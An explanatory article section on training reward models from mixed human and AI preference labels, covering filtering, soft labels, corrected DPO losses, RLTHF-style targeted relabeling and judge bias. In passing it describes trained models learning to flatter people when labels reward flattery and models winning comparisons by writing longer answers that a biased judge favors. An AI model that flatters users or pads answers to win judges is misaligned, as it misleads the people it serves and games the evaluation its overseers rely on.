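The human's labels are the least accurate overall, but they would train a better reward model than the AI's because they favor the right answer in both groups. In practice, people make systematic errors too. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined for format bias, the answers people preferred were on average 20 percent longer than the ones they rejected, and the answers GPT-4 preferred were 36 percent longer. The two datasets contained different answers, so the comparison is rough.

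Dropping disputed pairs leaves only 150 of the 400 pairs in which the shorter answer is better, and half of those 150 have the wrong label, so the reward model can no longer learn from them when a short answer should win. This removes most of the evidence against the AI's bias and keeps the cases in which the human made the same error. Overall accuracy still looks excellent, so a developer who checks only that would miss the problem.

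Shared errors also reduce the gain in accuracy. If the two labelers are both wrong on 10 percent of pairs, instead of the 3.75 percent expected by chance, they agree on 1,600 pairs, and 1,400 of those labels (87.5 percent) are right. These labels are barely more accurate than the AI's full set, and the hard pairs are still missing.

Removing biased data can also lower a reward model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, which made up 57 percent of their data. This removed the bias, but accuracy fell from 71.4 to 64.4 percent on difficult chat questions and from 83.1 to 75.5 percent on safety. Keeping the pairs and training the reward model to score formatting separately from quality reduced the bias almost as much, and lowered accuracy in either category by only a fraction of a point, if at all. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic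 Guidance* (2025) repeated the test with a different correction and again found that filtering substantially lowered performance.

Discarded pairs can also contain useful information. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned 40 million preference pairs and set aside 14 million. When they flipped the labels of discarded pairs and added them back, their best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. They had reason to flip these labels because the cleaning process had judged the rejected answer to be the better one. When two labelers of similar quality disagree, there is no such reason to reverse either label.

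### Soft labels

A *soft label* records a probability instead of a winner. If p is the probability that A is better, the training loss for the pair is:

loss = −p × ln σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − p) × ln σ(r_B − r_A)

If a soft label gives A a probability of p, the loss is smallest when the reward model gives A the same probability. In the example, the AI is right in 65 percent of disputes, so a soft label of 65–35 in its favor leads to a score gap of 0.62. With a hard label, widening the gap always lowers the loss, so training can make the reward model very confident about a pair on which the labelers disagreed. A soft label also suits pairs on which people legitimately differ, if it records the share of people who prefer each answer.

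Soft labels help only if the probabilities are accurate for each kind of pair. The 65 percent in the example is an average over two kinds of dispute. The AI is right in all 25 disputes where it chose the shorter answer, but in only 64 percent of the 625 where it chose the longer one. A developer could estimate these two rates from an audit sample and use a different soft label for each kind of dispute. Using the average for both would give too little weight to the AI's choices of the shorter answer, which are rare but more reliable.

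### Correcting the loss

Another approach keeps every label but changes the loss to cancel the expected effect of the errors. Researchers often test it with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for random flips at a known rate e:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the recorded label − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

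A recorded label is right with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e. Averaged over both cases, the corrected loss equals the loss for the true label because the terms for the wrong label cancel. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, a small denominator, here 1 − 2e, causes trouble. At an e of 15 percent, the recorded label gets a weight of 1.2 and the reversed one −0.2. At 45 percent, the weights are 5.5 and −4.5, so a few labels that happen to be wrong can dominate the training.

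The formula can also make patterned errors worse. In the length example, the AI's overall error rate is 15 percent, but it is right on only 25 percent of the pairs where the shorter answer is better. Setting e to 15 percent would in effect lower that 25 percent to (0.25 − 0.15) / 0.70, or 14 percent. The correction assumes that most labels in every group are right, so here it pushes the model further toward the longer answer.

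Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, avoid this by measuring the bias on a smaller set of pairs that have both human and AI labels:

corrected loss = loss on the AI labels − (loss on the AI labels − loss on the human labels, over pairs with both)

This method applies prediction-powered inference to training. It doesn't require errors to be random or their rate to be known. If the human-labeled answers came from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the AI-labeled ones. The bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one has a part that depends on the number of human labels, n. That part is proportional to √(ν / n), where ν is the rate at which the AI and humans disagree. If ν falls from 40 to 10 percent, that part stays the same with a quarter as many human labels.

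In their main experiments, the researchers flipped 40 percent of the labels in each dataset at random to imitate an AI labeler, then restored the true label on 20 percent of the pairs. They compared ordinary DPO on the mixed labels, DPO with the corrected loss, and DPO on all the true labels. Each figure below is the trained model's win rate against a baseline answer.

| Task | Mixed labels | Corrected loss | All true labels | Judge |
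|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | A separate sentiment classifier |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | GPT-4o-mini |
| Dialogue with a real AI labeler | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | Qwen3-30B |

The gains are large, but the first three rows test the method only on random flips, although Xia and colleagues designed it for systematic bias. The last row is closer to the real problem. It uses a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the AI labeler and the larger Qwen3-30B in place of human labelers. The two models agreed on 62.4 percent of pairs, and the corrected loss closed about 60 percent of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on true labels.

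The framework also treats human labels as the target, so its correction does not remove human errors. The same is true when evaluators correct an AI judge's scores. If people reward flattery and the AI does not, the corrected model will learn to flatter. A developer who has better labels, such as an expert panel's verdicts on a random sample, can use them in place of ordinary human labels. The mathematics stays the same, but the model moves toward the panel's judgment.

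*DeDPO* (2026) reports similar results for image generators. Training on 25 percent human and 75 percent AI labels with a corrected loss was competitive with training on human labels alone, while mixing the two kinds of label without the correction did worse. The evaluation used automatic quality scores and an AI judge.

### Choosing which items people label

Developers can also send people the pairs where human review is most likely to change the label. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform after training on any mix of human and AI labels, and used it to choose which pairs to send to people. The resulting mix produced a better reward model than human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate complexity or moderate safety concerns.

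Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, instead looked for likely mistakes in labels from GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on the labels.
2. They rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the recorded label.
3. They flip the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly and send the next most doubtful pairs for human labeling.
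4. They train a new reward model on the human-labeled pairs, counting each one several times, together with the pairs whose AI labels look most reliable. Then they repeat the process.

Adding human labels to 6 percent of a dataset of conversations raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 percent. Relabeling a random 6 percent would have corrected only about 6 percent of GPT-4o's mistakes. The method relies on GPT-4o being right about most easy pairs, because the reward model can flag only labels that clash with the main pattern it has learned. If the AI labeler consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model will learn that preference, and the labels that look suspicious may be the correct ones.

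The researchers then trained language models on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

| Labels used for training | Win rate on conversations | Win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels | 51.0% | 59.4% |
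| Human labels after automatic flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The "human" corrections that RLTHF received in the last row came from labels already revised using another reward model. Xu and colleagues considered many of the original human labels wrong, so they trained a reward model on the labels and flipped those it contradicted, in 25 percent of the conversations and 20 percent of the summaries. They used the result as the ground truth in all their experiments. The revision probably made the corrections easier for RLTHF's own reward model to learn from, so corrections from newly hired annotators might help less.

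Training on the original human labels did 1.8 points better than training on GPT-4o's labels for conversations and 0.2 points better for summaries. With 4,000 test prompts, both differences are within the margin of error of about 2 points. The study therefore gives little reason to prefer either labeler overall, but it is good evidence for choosing carefully which labels to correct.

The information annotators have also affects how much their labels help. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check labels under three conditions, using separate but similar sets of pairs. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their checking raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points, from 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each request should contain, and 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI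 assistants and run code. In a related test, checking by AI models alone added 0.1 points. A developer who sends disputed pairs to people without giving them better evidence may therefore see little improvement.

### Who judges the trained model

Comparing models trained on different labels requires a judge, which can share a labeler's bias. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one has learned from an AI labeler to write longer ones. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 62 percent of the time, that model will have a 62 percent win rate. When the judge is the same model as the labeler, or a close relative, a win shows that training moved the model toward the preferences of that model family but doesn't establish that the labels were right.

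In several of the experiments by Xia and colleagues, the same model supplied the "true" labels and judged the trained models. Qwen3-30B did both in the dialogue test with a real AI labeler, and Qwen3-1.7B did both in a second method's main tests on summaries and dialogue. These results are useful because they show that the corrections recover the preferences of whichever model supplied the true labels, but they don't show whether the corrections recover human preferences. The movie-review test avoids the problem because GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and a separate classifier scored the reviews. In the first set of tests on summaries and dialogue, people supplied the true labels and GPT-4o-mini was only the judge.

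Xu and colleagues chose a judge from a different company because GPT models had supplied the AI labels. That rules out direct favoritism but not shared errors, which are also common between models from different companies. The researchers also asked the judge to favor concise answers, which should reduce any bias toward length. Liu and colleagues' annotation experiments used benchmarks with fixed labels instead of a judge. Such benchmarks are a better check where the labels rest on correct answers or passing tests, but the experiments measured the reward model, not a language model trained with it.

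Lee and colleagues trained one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then had people compare each model's summaries with those of the starting model. The raters preferred the summaries from the model trained on human labels 73 percent of the time and those from the model trained on AI labels 71 percent of the time. Any tastes the raters shared with the human labelers would have favored the model trained on human labels, so the near tie is encouraging for AI labels. But the raters, the human labelers and the AI labeler could all have favored summaries with the same confident mistakes.

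The robot experiments by Li and colleagues avoid the problem because the simulator calculates how well each robot moves. Developers can similarly run tests on code and check mathematical proofs. For medical or legal advice, they can have experts with access to the sources rate the answers without knowing which labels trained each model. They should also compare answers of similar length, so that a preference for longer text doesn't determine the result.
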